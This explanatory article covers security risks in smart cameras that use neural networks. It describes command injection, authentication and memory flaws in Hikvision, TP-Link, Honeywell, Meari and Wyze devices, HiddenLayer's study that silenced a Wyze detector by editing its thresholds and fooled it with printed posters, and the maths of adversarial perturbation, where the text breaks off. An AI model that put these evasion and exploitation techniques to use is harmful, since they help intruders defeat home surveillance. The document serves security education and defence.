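# Security risks when neural networks replace hand-written software in cameras, sensors and other connected devices

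## From hand-written rules to trained models inside devices

Cameras, microphones, vehicles and many other connected devices have to recognise things such as a person at a door, a spoken command or a stop sign. Programmers used to write the rules for this by hand. Many devices now use a neural network instead, which is a long calculation whose numbers a computer has adjusted until the results fit a large set of examples. This has greatly improved recognition, but it also creates a security risk, because somebody can prepare an input that makes the network give a wrong answer even when every line of the surrounding software is correct.

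Hand-written code is software whose behaviour a programmer spelled out in instructions. A trained model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from adjusting numbers, called weights, to fit example data. This adjustment is called training. To train a person detector, engineers collect pictures in which someone has drawn a box around every person. They run the network on the pictures, measure the error in its boxes and labels, and use an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. After many steps, the engineers copy the finished weights to the device, which then only runs the model, a process called inference.

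### One frame through a smart camera

Raspberry Pi, a maker of small low-cost computers, sells a $70 camera module called the *AI Camera*, with a Sony image chip that can run a neural network itself. The module's documentation covers nearly every step from capturing an image to raising an alert.

Light passes through the lens onto the chip, which has 4056 × 3040 pixels. A small image processor on the same chip turns the raw readings into a colour picture, then crops and shrinks it to the size the network requires. One of the supplied object detectors takes 320 × 320 pixels, less than 1% of the sensor's pixel count. The shrunken picture, a grid of numbers called the input tensor, goes to an accelerator, a circuit built for the network's multiplications. Sony (2020) reported a processing time of 3.1 milliseconds for MobileNet V1, a small recognition network.

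The model's weights are stored in an ordinary file on the attached computer. When the camera starts, a driver uploads that file to the chip along with the chip's firmware, the stored software that runs a device's hardware, network connection and functions. According to All About Circuits, the chip has only 8.4 megabytes for firmware, weights and working memory together. The inference runtime is the hand-written code that loads a trained model and computes its output. In this camera, much of that work happens inside the image chip, while on other devices it happens on the main processor.

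The accelerator outputs another grid of numbers. For each candidate object, the grid contains the corners of a box, a category and a score between 0 and 1. A hand-written program on the main computer reads the grid and drops every candidate below the confidence threshold, the score a detection must reach before the device acts on it. The threshold is stored in a plain settings file. The raw scores fluctuate from frame to frame, so the program also smooths them over time. Raspberry Pi's code for turning the network's output into boxes on the screen is no more than 300 lines long.

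After a home camera detects a person, alert logic checks whether the owner wants to hear about a person in that part of the picture at that hour. Network code sends the alert and the video to a cloud service, which stores them and passes them to a phone. Manufacturers divide the work between camera and cloud in different ways, and sometimes split a single feature between the two. According to Google's *Learn how Nest cameras detect sound and motion*, Nest cameras compute and match faceprints themselves, while the cloud service manages the library of face images.

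In the Raspberry Pi design, the video that the owner watches goes through a different image processor from the one that feeds the network, and applications do not normally receive the network's input. Someone who reviews the footage after a missed intruder therefore sees a picture that is larger than the one the model scored and was processed differently.

### Where each system keeps its idea of a person

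Motion, a free program that turns a computer and a camera into an alarm, uses a hand-written rule to detect motion. It compares each frame with the previous one, filters out noise and counts the changed pixels. If the count exceeds a threshold, 1,500 by default in Motion's *Config Option Threshold*, the program reports motion. The default threshold is about 0.5% of a 640 × 480 image, the default size in Motion's *Basic Setup*. Milestone Systems' *Specify threshold to define motion* describes the same kind of rule in commercial surveillance software.

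This rule responds to any large enough change in pixels, whether a burglar, a bird or a swaying branch causes it. An owner who gets too many false alarms from birds can only raise the threshold. The rule also misses a burglar who is so far away, or moves so slowly, that too few pixels change. It defines an intruder entirely by that threshold, a single integer that anyone with access to the settings can read.

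Frigate, a program that records and analyses video from home cameras, adds a trained detector. Under the example settings in Frigate's *Filters*, the program discards any single-frame score for a person below 0.5 and accepts a tracked object as a person once the median of its recent scores reaches 0.7. In a worked example with stricter settings of 0.6 and 0.85, an object that scores 0.70, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.90 in successive frames counts as detected only at the fourth, because the median prevents one unusual frame from determining the result.

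An owner can read and change the 0.7 threshold. The rest of the definition lies in the weights, often millions of them, and no single weight stands for a leg or a face. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for another, because a low one lets false detections through and a high one rejects real people. Frigate offers some hand-written rules, such as limits on the size and shape of a box, which can reject a leaf labelled as a dog or a large tree labelled as a person. But to change what the model itself labels as a person, someone has to retrain it on different examples.

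Hand-written rules often still run before the trained model. Frigate's *Tuning Motion Detection* describes a pixel-change check that runs first, so that the detector examines only regions where something moved. This saves computing power, but the detector never examines a person who does not trigger the check. When about 80% of the image changes at once, the program by default treats this as lightning or a switch to night vision and recalibrates. The document acknowledges that a doorbell camera may therefore miss someone who walks directly in front of it. A better detector would not prevent this, because the fault is in the rule that runs before it.

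### The "Software 2.0" argument

In *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy (2017), a former head of AI at Tesla, made the best-known case for replacing hand-written software with neural networks. He argued that they are a new way of writing software, not just another tool for programmers. In what he called Software 1.0, a programmer specifies one exact program by writing each line. In Software 2.0, an engineer states a goal, such as matching the labels on a set of pictures, and writes only a rough skeleton of the program, the network's architecture. A search then finds the network's weights.

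Karpathy compared training a neural network to compiling a program. The dataset and architecture are the source code, and the trained network is the compiled program. When the network fails on a rare case, its developers add labelled examples of that case and train it again. He expected the method to spread wherever collecting examples is easier than writing the program, as it is for images and speech. The analogy implies that anyone who can alter the training examples can change the resulting program, though he did not pursue this point.

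Two of the advantages he listed bear directly on security. A typical network performs the same number of arithmetic operations for every picture, so it cannot fall into an unintended endless loop. It also uses a fixed amount of memory, which leaves little room for memory leaks. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (Böhme, Bodden and colleagues, 2024) points out that mistakes in handling memory have long been a main concern of software security because so much critical code is written in C and C++. A chain of multiplications leaves fewer opportunities for such mistakes than a sprawling program does.

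That advantage applies only to the arithmetic, however. As Karpathy noted, somebody still has to write the multiplication routine by hand. Somebody also has to write the code that opens the model file and sets aside memory for it. Errors in this code are ordinary programming errors. Karpathy also allowed for networks whose computation varies with the input. Language models, which some home cameras now use to describe events, are an example, because a longer description takes longer to produce.

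Karpathy himself lists a few drawbacks. Engineers may have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Networks can also "silently fail", for instance by absorbing a bias from their training data that nobody notices. The essay gives only one sentence to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. For a security camera, silent failure may be the worst of these problems. A program that crashes usually leaves a trace, but a detector that misses a person returns an ordinary empty result, so the event log looks the same as if nobody had been there.

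Boykis (2017) objected soon afterwards that the best way to understand software is to know how it was written and to have source code that one can change. The compiler analogy is weakest here, because a programmer can usually trace a fault in a compiled program to particular lines, while tracing a camera's failure to detect a person to particular training pictures is far less certain. Most security tools also work by processing human-written instructions, and Böhme and colleagues say that how to establish anything about a program whose behaviour emerges from a network of weights is an open research question.

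### How far the replacement has gone

Sony's chip moves recognition into the image sensor itself. It stacks a layer of pixels on a layer of logic and can send out a description of the scene without an image. Sending only the description improves privacy, as Sony says, but it leaves the owner with no picture to check the description against. The model is stored in rewritable memory, so a shop can switch the same camera from counting visitors to spotting empty shelves by loading different weights.

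Home cameras combine trained models with older methods. Each Nest camera runs several trained models, including one that draws boxes around objects such as packages and vehicles, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. For anything other than people, animals and moving vehicles, the camera falls back on a general check for motion, which a branch in the wind can trigger, according to Google's *How Nest cameras detect sound and motion*. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* that the AI-written descriptions of camera events can now mention the sounds of barking dogs, breaking glass and footsteps for customers on the higher subscription.

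EZVIZ, a subsidiary of the surveillance company Hikvision, has announced an indoor camera that recognises up to 130 categories of object on the device. According to ChannelNews' *EZVIZ Pushes Subscription-Free AI Security, New Range Shown At IFA 2026* (2026), owners of the current model should get the upgraded recognition through an internet update. Such an update can change what a camera recognises after it has been installed.

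Public accounts of driving software are less detailed. *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* (Trencseni, 2025) summarises a talk in which Karpathy used Tesla as an example of a company that replaced rules written in C++ with vision networks. The summary gives no figure for how much of the car's software Tesla replaced.

Trencseni doubts the larger claim. He writes that operating-system kernels, browsers and most business logic still run on hand-written code. In a connected camera, nearly everything except recognition is also hand-written: the login page, the network connection, the update mechanism, the drivers, the alert logic and the inference runtime. A manufacturer that adds a trained model keeps almost all of the old components, along with any errors they contain.

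### The attack surface and four attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule, such as the rule that only the owner may watch the video. An exploit is the input or series of actions that uses the flaw. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence a system.

Motion's developers warn that anyone who can reach the program's remote control port can run any command on the computer with the privileges of the user who started Motion, and they advise owners to make the port unreachable from the internet. Exposing the port is a programmer error in the sense used here, a mistake in hand-written code or configuration that lets an attacker break a security rule. Command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command, is another such error.

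A trained model may contain no programming mistake to find. Böhme and colleagues list three broad types of attack on learned systems, and expect that there are more: manipulating the training data, manipulating the finished system's results to escape detection, and extracting sensitive data from the system. Which of these an attacker can attempt, and which programming errors they can exploit, depends first on their position relative to the system.

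| Position | What the attacker can do | Parts within reach |
|---|---|---|
| In view of the sensor | Change what the camera or microphone picks up, with clothing, printed patterns, light or sound | Image chip, motion rule, trained model |
| On the network | Send data to the device or its cloud account, from inside the home network or from the internet | Login, control ports, video stream, update code |
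| Holding the device | Open it, read its storage, study or replace what is there | Firmware, weights, settings, stored passwords |
| Upstream in the supply chain | Change data, models or code before they reach the owner | Training data, ready-made models, software libraries, updates |

An attacker standing in front of a camera needs no password and sends nothing over the network, but has to be there in person. Physical access is easy to get for an attacker who only wants to study the firmware and weights, because they can buy the same device in a shop. Tampering with a model or update before it reaches devices may take months, but the altered version can reach every customer who installs it.

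Attackers can also combine positions. Someone might take apart a purchased camera to learn how its detector scores people, then use that knowledge when walking past an identical camera. On a system like Raspberry Pi's, software loads the model from a file when the camera starts, so an intruder who gains enough control of the computer over the network could replace that file and leave the rest of the software untouched.

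## Programmer errors in connected cameras

An intruder must get into a camera before swapping its model file over the network. Four kinds of programming error keep making this possible: command injection, missing authentication, shared or built-in passwords, and memory corruption. Security staff refer to these errors using two public catalogues. CVE numbers each specific flaw in a product, and CWE classifies the kinds of weakness behind those flaws.

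### Command injection

A camera's settings page often needs the operating system to do something, such as set the clock or fetch a file. A programmer can do this with code that inserts whatever the user typed into a text command and passes it to the shell, the program that runs such commands. But the shell treats some characters as the end of one command and the start of another. An attacker can type a value that contains such a character followed by a command of their own, and the shell runs that command too. The attacker's command has the same privileges as the program that passed it on, which on a camera often means full control of the device.

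The programmer can prevent this by passing the user's value to the operating system separately, so that no shell interprets it, or by rejecting any value that contains characters outside a short permitted list. Either change usually takes a few lines of code.

According to Check Point Research, the Chinese surveillance equipment maker Hikvision made this mistake in its products' web server. The flaw, CVE-2021-36260, lets anyone who can reach an unpatched camera or recorder run commands on it without a password. GreyNoise's *Spike in Attacks Targeting Digital Video Recorders in Ukraine* (2026) shows that attackers were still trying it five years later. GreyNoise runs decoy systems on the internet to record attacks. It had seen almost no attempts against Ukraine for months, until they jumped on 23 September 2026. They stopped on 1 October. Four internet addresses sent nearly all of them, and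 every recorded request from those four was the same test of whether the device would run a command. The attackers used a ready-made template for Nuclei, an open-source program that checks systems for known flaws, so they did not have to work out the attack themselves.

A hijacked recorder could show an attacker an area before and after a missile strike. GreyNoise cannot say whether the surge was related to the Russian strikes of those days, and it cannot tell from its decoys whether the attackers took over any real cameras. However, *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras* describes files from one operator's server, including a list of 58 compromised cameras and a log of live viewing sessions. The operator relied on known flaws in Hikvision and Dahua cameras.

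The security company SonicWall counted more than 67 million attempted attacks on Hikvision cameras in British networks in 2025, about a fifth of all medium- and high-severity attacks, according to Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign*. Attackers can make such attempts with little effort by using scanning programs, so the figure is a poor measure of how many cameras they control.

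### Missing authentication

Authentication checks that the person making a request is who they claim to be. A camera's web interface has many addresses, called endpoints, each of which performs one function, such as showing video or changing a password. Programmers have to add a login check to every sensitive endpoint. If they forget one, an attacker can use that endpoint without logging in.

Some Honeywell cameras had an endpoint that anyone could use to change the email address for recovering a forgotten password, according to *CVE-2026-1670 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. An attacker could enter their own address, request a password reset and take over the account. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CISA warned of account takeovers and unauthorised access to video, according to TechRadar's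 *Honeywell CCTV cameras vulnerable to hijacking which allows hackers to crack passwords*, but had not listed the flaw as one that attackers were using.

A camera can also have a login check that fails. ThaiCERT's *TP-Link Releases Patch for CVE-2026-0629* (2026) describes a flaw in more than 32 models of TP-Link's VIGI business cameras. During password recovery, the camera relied on information about the process stored in the user's browser. An attacker could change that information and reset the administrator's password without any verification.

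### Two errors in sequence

An attacker could combine errors in the login code of TP-Link's Tapo home cameras. When an owner logs in, the camera sends a challenge and checks the app's response, which is computed from the challenge and the owner's password, so the password never has to cross the network. The security company OPSWAT reports in *Authentication Bypass and DoS Vulnerabilities* that two of its researchers found a second path through the login code with a weaker check. Under certain conditions, that path accepted a value the camera had just sent, so an attacker could send the value back and get a valid administrator session after a few requests. TP-Link's *Security Advisory* (2026) confirms the flaw in the C120 and C200 models.

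The bypass gave access to settings and possibly to live video and recordings. In October 2026, the same researchers showed how to use it to take over the whole camera, according to Cybernews' *TP-Link Tapo camera flaw lets hackers seize full control*. The attacker logs in through the bypass, turns on a hidden diagnostic service meant for maintenance and manufacturing, and restarts the camera. That service inserts outside text into system commands without adequate checks, so the attacker can inject a command and gain full control. They can then install malicious software or attack other machines on the network.

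This chain works only for someone already on the same local network, and nobody has found evidence of its use against real owners. But a local network may include guests, neighbours who know the Wi-Fi password and any device an attacker has already hijacked. Attackers can also use surveillance equipment to enter a larger network. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using security cameras to break into corporate networks*, attackers used internet-facing GeoVision surveillance systems to get into 13 organisations, where they interfered with antivirus software and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

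CVE entries describe flaws one at a time, which can make a chain of them look less serious than it is. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued at a forum in July that entries should show how flaws combine when the combination changes the real risk (CVE Program, 2026).

### Default and hard-coded credentials

A default password is one that the manufacturer gives to every device it ships, such as "admin". Owners can usually change it, but many don't. A hard-coded credential is a password or secret key written into the software, where the owner cannot change it. Anyone who gets a copy of the software can search it for the credential, and if the same one works for every customer, whoever finds it can get into every device.

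Meari Technology makes cameras and baby monitors that other companies sell under their own brand names. PetaPixel's *Anyone Could Have Been Watching Your Kids on Certain Baby Monitors* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Verge, reports that the French researcher Sammy Azdoufal extracted a single key from Meari's Android app that gave him access to devices in 118 countries. By his own count, 1.1 million devices were reachable, though this does not mean that anyone watched all of them.

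The key was only one of Meari's errors. Its cameras sent notifications to a broker, a server that passes each message on to whoever has subscribed to it. The broker should have checked that each subscriber owned the camera. According to eSecurity Planet's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors and Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*, it did not, so anyone with a free account could receive messages from other people's cameras. Azdoufal said he saw thousands of messages from more than 2,000 cameras within minutes on one regional broker.

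Digitec reports that Meari ignored Azdoufal's first warnings and reacted only after he found a server that exposed the contact details of all 678 employees. Meari later paid him €24,000. Azdoufal says the company has fixed most of the flaws.

### Memory corruption

Programs in C and C++ must set aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, before copying data into it. Neither language stops a program from copying in more data than the buffer can hold, and the excess overwrites the adjacent memory. On the stack, the part of memory where a function keeps its working data, this can include the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the function ends. An attacker who controls the excess data may be able to replace that address and make the camera run code they choose. If the new address is invalid, the program crashes.

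TP-Link's *Security Advisory on Vulnerabilities in Tapo C100 (CVE-2025-14300), Tapo C200* describes an error in the camera's code for ONVIF, a standard that lets cameras and recorders from different manufacturers work together. ONVIF messages contain labels with a short prefix, and the code copied this prefix into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking the prefix's length. TP-Link classes the result as remote code execution, meaning that an attacker on the network can run their own program on the camera.

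Other Tapo flaws have a similar cause and milder effects. *CVE-2026-1871* (INCIBE, 2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the C200 does not properly check the length of a field in video-stream login requests. An oversized field crashes the service and reboots the camera, so the owner loses the live picture until it restarts. In April, TP-Link (2026) announced several more overflows in the C520WS, another model, also because the code did not check the size of incoming data.

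### Easy to repeat, slow to repair

Most of these errors have a cause that a programmer can identify, such as a missing length check, an endpoint without a login check or a key stored in an app. The programmer can often fix it in a few lines, then rerun the attack to confirm that it fails. TASZK's *TVE-2026-05* describes an exception, in which the design of the Tapo login exchange lets an attacker on the local network test password guesses offline, where the camera cannot limit the number of tries. Fixing such a weakness probably means changing both the camera and the app.

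The attacks are also easy to repeat. Cameras of the same model and firmware version run the same code, so a request that works on one will usually work on the others, and a scanner can try it on every device it reaches. Attacks that corrupt memory are less reliable, because making a camera run new code rather than crash depends on the exact layout of its memory.

Writing the fix is often the smallest part of the repair. OPSWAT reported the Tapo login bypass on 16 April 2026. TP-Link confirmed it on 10 July and released new firmware on 18 August, four months after the report. Owners then had to install it. According to the CVE record at GCVE (2026), users affected by the Honeywell flaw should contact the company for information about a patch. Owners of Meari's cameras may not know that Meari made them. Azdoufal suggested that they look for Meari's server names in their app.

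Many devices never get the repair. SecuriTricks' *Novel Use of "mount" Spotted in Hikvision Attacks* (2025), a summary of another company's research, reports that more than one million internet-facing targets may still have the 2021 Hikvision flaw, though nobody had tested them individually. Attackers evidently still try old flaws. SANS ISC (2025), which collects reports of attacks from volunteers, was still recording probes for a 2017 Hikvision login flaw in September 2025. In June 2026, GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) reported that two machines on Dutch networks were using the 2021 flaw at scale.

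Repairs to a cloud service are much faster. When a company adds an ownership check to its broker, it protects every connected camera at once, and no owner has to install anything.

### AI tools and the number of reported flaws

In 2026, AI systems that search code for flaws greatly increased the number of flaws reported. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers by early August, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Madison Ficorilli of GitHub believed this was already an annual record for any of the roughly 530 organisations that may issue them. CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, clearly more than a year earlier. The CVE Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to issue numbers for flaws that their models find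 in certain software.

Ficorilli said that inaccurate AI-written reports flooded software maintainers in the first four months of the year. The models then improved and most reports became valid, but the remaining false ones became harder to spot. Some participants in the CVE Program's July forum described at least ten times as many reports as before. The participants had chosen to attend a meeting about this problem, and the organisers treated the survey as a trial, so the answers do not give a reliable average.

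The number of published CVE entries is an imperfect measure of this growth. Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security pointed out at the forum that people still have to review a finding before it becomes an entry. He saw signs of recent growth but warned against relying on anecdotes to explain it. CVE identifiers are not a running count of flaws either, because organisations reserve numbers in advance and do not use all of them. The Tapo command injection, CVE-2026-102369, is therefore not necessarily the 102,369th flaw of the year.

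A growing catalogue of published flaws does not necessarily mean more danger. Several speakers at the forum said that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number that attackers use. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that talk of an apocalypse does harm, and that the growth partly reflects better reporting. But even participants who found AI useful said that organisations could not repair real flaws as fast as AI tools found them. Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written repairs he discussed needed no changes from a human reviewer, and that the bank's frequent software releases put repairs into use quickly. A bank can release repairs quickly because it controls its own servers, but a camera maker has to test new firmware on each model and then get it onto devices in other people's homes.

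### Whether device firmware is especially exposed

Schneier (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that software in connected devices will be particularly vulnerable to attackers with AI tools, because it tends to be of much lower quality, it often has no dedicated team to update it, and sometimes nobody can patch it at all.

The camera cases support the claim about maintenance. Attackers still look for Hikvision flaws from 2017 and 2021, and Meari ignored a researcher who had found a way into its customers' cameras. TP-Link is a partial counterexample. It confirmed its flaws, published advisories and released new firmware, though it took four months to fix the login bypass.

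The evidence that firmware is worse than other software is weaker. The errors in these cameras are basic, and TP-Link lists recent command injections and a buffer overflow in its routers and Wi-Fi equipment too. But a long list of advisories can also mean that many researchers are looking, especially at a cheap and popular camera. A fair comparison would require equally thorough searches of both kinds of software, which none of these cases provides.

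It is also unclear how much AI has changed the risk to cameras so far. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on open-source software, because flaws are easier to find when the source code is available. Most camera firmware is closed, but it usually contains open-source libraries, so a flaw that an AI tool finds in a library can affect many devices whose makers do not know about it. Schneier also believes that AI tools will soon be able to find flaws in a finished product without its source code. People can already do this, as OPSWAT's researchers did with the Tapo firmware, and their published account does not credit an AI tool with the discovery. The attackers in GreyNoise's records used a public test for a flaw from 2021, so they did not need to discover a new one.

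## One home camera attacked through its code and through its model

In 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer exploited a mistake in the hand-written code of a family of Wyze home cameras and misled the cameras' trained model by holding up pictures. These inexpensive cameras can detect people without sending video to the cloud. Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) describe both attacks in *AI'll Be Watching You*.

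HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, and its research feeds into its product, according to its *Advancing the Science of AI Security*. The company therefore has an interest in showing that trained models are easy to attack, which makes its researchers' low opinion of their own picture attack more believable.

### A command in the Wi-Fi name

The main target was the Wyze Cam V3 Pro. During setup, the owner types the home Wi-Fi network's name into an app, which puts the name in a QR code for the camera to read. The camera then inserted the name, without checking it, into a shell command that looked for the network. This was a command injection flaw like those in the Hikvision and Tapo cameras.

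The researchers found the flaw through the camera's logs. Wyze encrypts these logs, but the key is written into the software and was the same on every camera they checked. The decrypted logs listed the shell commands the camera had run, and one of them contained the Wi-Fi name. The researchers then entered a Wi-Fi name that included a harmless test command. A new file on the camera's memory card confirmed that the camera had run the command as root, the account with full control of the device.

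The app accepted no more than 32 characters for a name, and the injection stopped the camera from joining the Wi-Fi network. The researchers got round both problems with programs stored on the memory card. Using the card is easy with a camera on a desk, but a burglar would have to take down somebody else's camera, or at least reach its card slot.

### The same flaw in a newer camera

Wyze fixed the V3 Pro before HiddenLayer could report the flaw, because another company had already found the same kind of error. The security company Sonar won $30,000 at the Pwn2Own Toronto hacking contest in October 2023 for a command injection on the older Wyze Cam v3, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Toronto 2023* (2023). Zero Day Initiative's *Wyze Cam v3 Wi-Fi SSID OS Command Injection* (2024) records that the contest's organisers told Wyze about it on 9 November. Wyze's list of security fixes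 shows that the company corrected the handling of Wi-Fi names in seven camera and doorbell models between 18 and 24 January 2024, including the V3 Pro on 22 January.

In March 2024, Wyze released a new camera, the V4. Its firmware was not yet available to download, so the researchers removed the camera's memory chip and read it. They found that the same software library contained the error Wyze had just fixed in the V3 Pro. The V4 receives the network name over Bluetooth instead of from a QR code, but the attack was otherwise almost identical.

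Tracey and colleagues do not explain how the flaw came back. Wyze may have built the V4's firmware from a copy of the library made before January. A fix protects only the copies of the code it is applied to, and a company with a dozen products may keep many copies.

HiddenLayer reported the V4 flaw on 3 June, and Wyze released a fix on 11 July, according to HiddenLayer's *Wyze Cam v4 Vulnerability Report* (2024). The flaw became public as CVE-2024-37066 on 19 July. Wyze (2024) described the update as "minor bug fixes", which gave owners little reason to install it quickly, although Wyze's security list mentions a command injection.

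HiddenLayer rated the flaw's severity at 6.8 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs physical access to the camera. Tenable's *CVE-2024-37066* (2024) shows a score of 8.8, which assumes that the attacker only has to be nearby, for example within Bluetooth range. All other inputs to the two scores are the same. Neither score accounts well for the fact that the attack works only during set-up.

The official catalogue entry for the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2024-37066* (2024), includes a July 2024 assessment by CISA. The agency knew of no attacks that used the flaw and judged that attackers could not automate such an attack, but that a successful one would give them total control. The entry lists the camera as the "V4 Pro", while HiddenLayer's advisory lists it as the V4, so a V4 owner who read the entry could wrongly conclude that the flaw did not affect their camera.

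### A person relabelled as a package

With full control of the V3 Pro, the researchers could examine how it recognises people. The program that operates the camera sends an image to a separate program, which runs the detector and returns labels and bounding boxes. The detector's weights were inside one of its library files. Two plain text files next to it listed the detector's five categories (person, vehicle, pet, package and face) and their confidence thresholds.

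The researchers edited these two files. They made the camera suppress its detections by changing the thresholds, and made a person appear as a package by swapping the labels. Neither result required changing the weights. The network could still compute the same scores as before, because the edits changed only how the surrounding code used those scores.

Changing the camera's settings could still do more damage than it sounds. An owner will probably notice if an intruder switches the camera off, but a camera with altered thresholds can still show a clear live picture and accept the owner's password while failing to report anyone at the door. Wyze says that, without a subscription, the V3 Pro offers alerts for people but not for packages, so a person relabelled as a package might trigger neither a person alert nor a package alert. The camera's ordinary motion detection could still react if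 the owner has turned it on.

Tracey and colleagues did not report whether their edits survived a restart. The edited files were in a folder for temporary data, and on the older V3 the researchers could make the camera download fresh copies from Wyze. HiddenLayer found that the V4 saves the injected command with the camera's settings and keeps it through restarts, so an intruder could probably use it to repeat the edits. The researchers also used it to put a V4 into a cycle of restarts that they could not stop.

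### A car held in front of a person

The other attack uses chosen pictures against the camera's detector and leaves the software unchanged. To choose the pictures, the researchers needed the detector's scores, which the V3 Pro does not normally pass to its main program. They first tried to run the detector on an ordinary computer, but it depends on an accelerator chip that their emulator could not imitate. They then wrote a test program to run on the camera itself, but it drew boxes in the wrong places. Finally, they sent pictures to Wyze's own detector on the camera and switched on its detailed logging, which included the scores.

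The researchers needed full control of a camera to study its model, but an attacker can hold up a picture without that control. AI Village's *2024 talks* (2024), the programme for their presentation at the hacker conference DEF CON, calls their method a "greybox" attack, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge of the system. The researchers could read the scores and thresholds, but they chose their pictures by trial and error and did not use the model's weights to calculate a pattern.

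The researchers first masked parts of a photograph and found that a face alone was not enough for the camera to detect a person. They also found that the camera alerted the owner only when the person score was above 0.50. Next they digitally pasted pictures of objects from other categories onto photographs of people. They kept the pictures and positions that changed the person score most, printed a few of the pictures, and held them up in front of a person.

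To check the result, they took each final photograph, masked out the printed picture and ran the detector again.

| Printed picture | Person score with the picture visible | Person score with the picture masked out | Score for the pictured object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No person detected | 0.82 | 0.87 (vehicle) |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.74 (pet) |

A large poster might defeat a detector simply by hiding most of the body. The masked versions help rule this out, because the mask hid the same part of the person as the poster did, yet the score stayed above 0.80. The images on the posters must therefore have made most of the difference. Holding a blank sheet of the same size in front of the camera would have tested this more directly, but the researchers did not report trying it.

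The score with the dog was only slightly too low to trigger an alert. A threshold of 0.40 would have caught the person behind the dog, but it would also have caused more false alarms. It might not have helped with the car, because the detector reported no person at all.

These results come from two photographs that the researchers had already picked out as the ones that worked best. They gave no success rate over repeated attempts, so the figures show that the attack can work but give little indication of how often it does.

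### Which attack would help an intruder more

To carry out the Wi-Fi attack, an intruder has to be near the camera while it is in set-up mode, or get hold of it and put it into that mode. An attacker using a poster can prepare it at home with a camera of the same model, and then only has to walk into the target camera's view. If attackers could not read the scores from their own camera, they would have to judge each poster by whether the app sent an alert, which would take much longer.

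The Wi-Fi attack is far more reliable than the poster attack. Once an intruder has edited the thresholds, the camera can miss everyone who walks past, without anyone carrying a poster. The posters worked inconsistently, and even a small change in distance or angle could alter the result. Someone walking from the gate to the front door would have to keep the poster in the right position all the way, since a single frame with a score above 0.50 might trigger an alert. Tracey and colleagues concluded that the posters were "too temperamental for practical use in an attack". According to SC Media's (2024) report on the DEF CON talk, both presenters considered the research too impractical to threaten camera owners.

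It is harder to say which attack could affect more cameras. The Wi-Fi flaw existed in at least eight Wyze models, including the V4, but an attacker had to go to each camera in turn. A poster that fools one camera could in principle fool every other camera with the same weights, but the researchers did not report whether a poster that worked on one camera model also worked on another. According to the talk's abstract, reproduced by tl;dr sec, this family of cameras had more than 100,000 combined reviews on Amazon, which indicates popularity but not how many cameras were in use.

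They also tested the two posters only against the detector on the device, so their results don't show how well the second detector, which Wyze runs in the cloud and sells by subscription, would cope with them. According to Wyze's *Is Edge AI Person Detection the same as Cam Plus?*, the cloud detector is more accurate and adds a verification step that the V3 Pro lacks on its own, though Wyze profits when customers believe this.

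A break-in through the Wi-Fi name leaves evidence in the software. The injected command remains in the saved settings, the edited files differ from Wyze's originals, and the V3 Pro's logs list the shell commands it runs. The camera may also lose its Wi-Fi connection, which an owner could notice. An intruder with full control can delete or repair much of this, but has to find it first.

After a poster attack, an expert examining the camera would find every file unchanged. Any evidence would be in the pictures, where a human viewer would immediately see somebody standing behind a large photograph of a car. However, the camera may not have saved one. Without a subscription, the V3 Pro's person detection saves only a still image, and a person it failed to detect would not trigger one.

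Wyze was still releasing security improvements for the V4 in December 2025, according to its *Firmware Updates* (2025). Wyze could counter the posters by retraining the detector on photographs of people holding them, but it would then have to check that the detector had not started falsely detecting people in pictures of cars and dogs. HiddenLayer's study led to one new CVE entry, for the injection in the V4.

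### After the 2024 study

Tracey and colleagues promised a second part on making digital attacks on the detector work in the physical world, but HiddenLayer does not appear to have published it. Schulz gave an interview to the podcast Hacked in December 2024, but the description of the episode, *Hacking Security Camera AI*, mentions no new results. The recent research in HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* is mainly about AI agents and language models.

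The researchers' conclusion about the posters therefore still holds, but only for ordinary photographs that they chose by trial. A pattern that a computer has optimised to lower the person score may work across a much wider range of distances and angles. An attacker also doesn't need a printed picture. Auburn University's *Assistant professor in CSSE exposes vulnerability in AI-powered security cameras* (2025) describes how laser light stopped smart doorbells from detecting people.

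## Why a trained model can be fooled without a coding error

HiddenLayer's researchers found their posters by trial and error. An attacker who knows a model's weights can instead calculate which changes to a picture will most reduce the model's score for "person". This works because the model adds up contributions from hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to notice can together change its answer.

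### The attack on a weighted sum

The simplest trained model that could look for a person is a weighted sum. It multiplies each pixel value *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and then adds a constant *b*:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*, or *s* = *w*·*x* + *b* for short

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) then turns the score *s* into a confidence between 0 and 1.

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most a small amount *ε*. To lower the score, they subtract *ε* from every value with a positive weight and add *ε* to every value with a negative weight. In both cases the change lowers the score by *ε* times the size of the weight, so the new score is

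*s*′ = *s* − *ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

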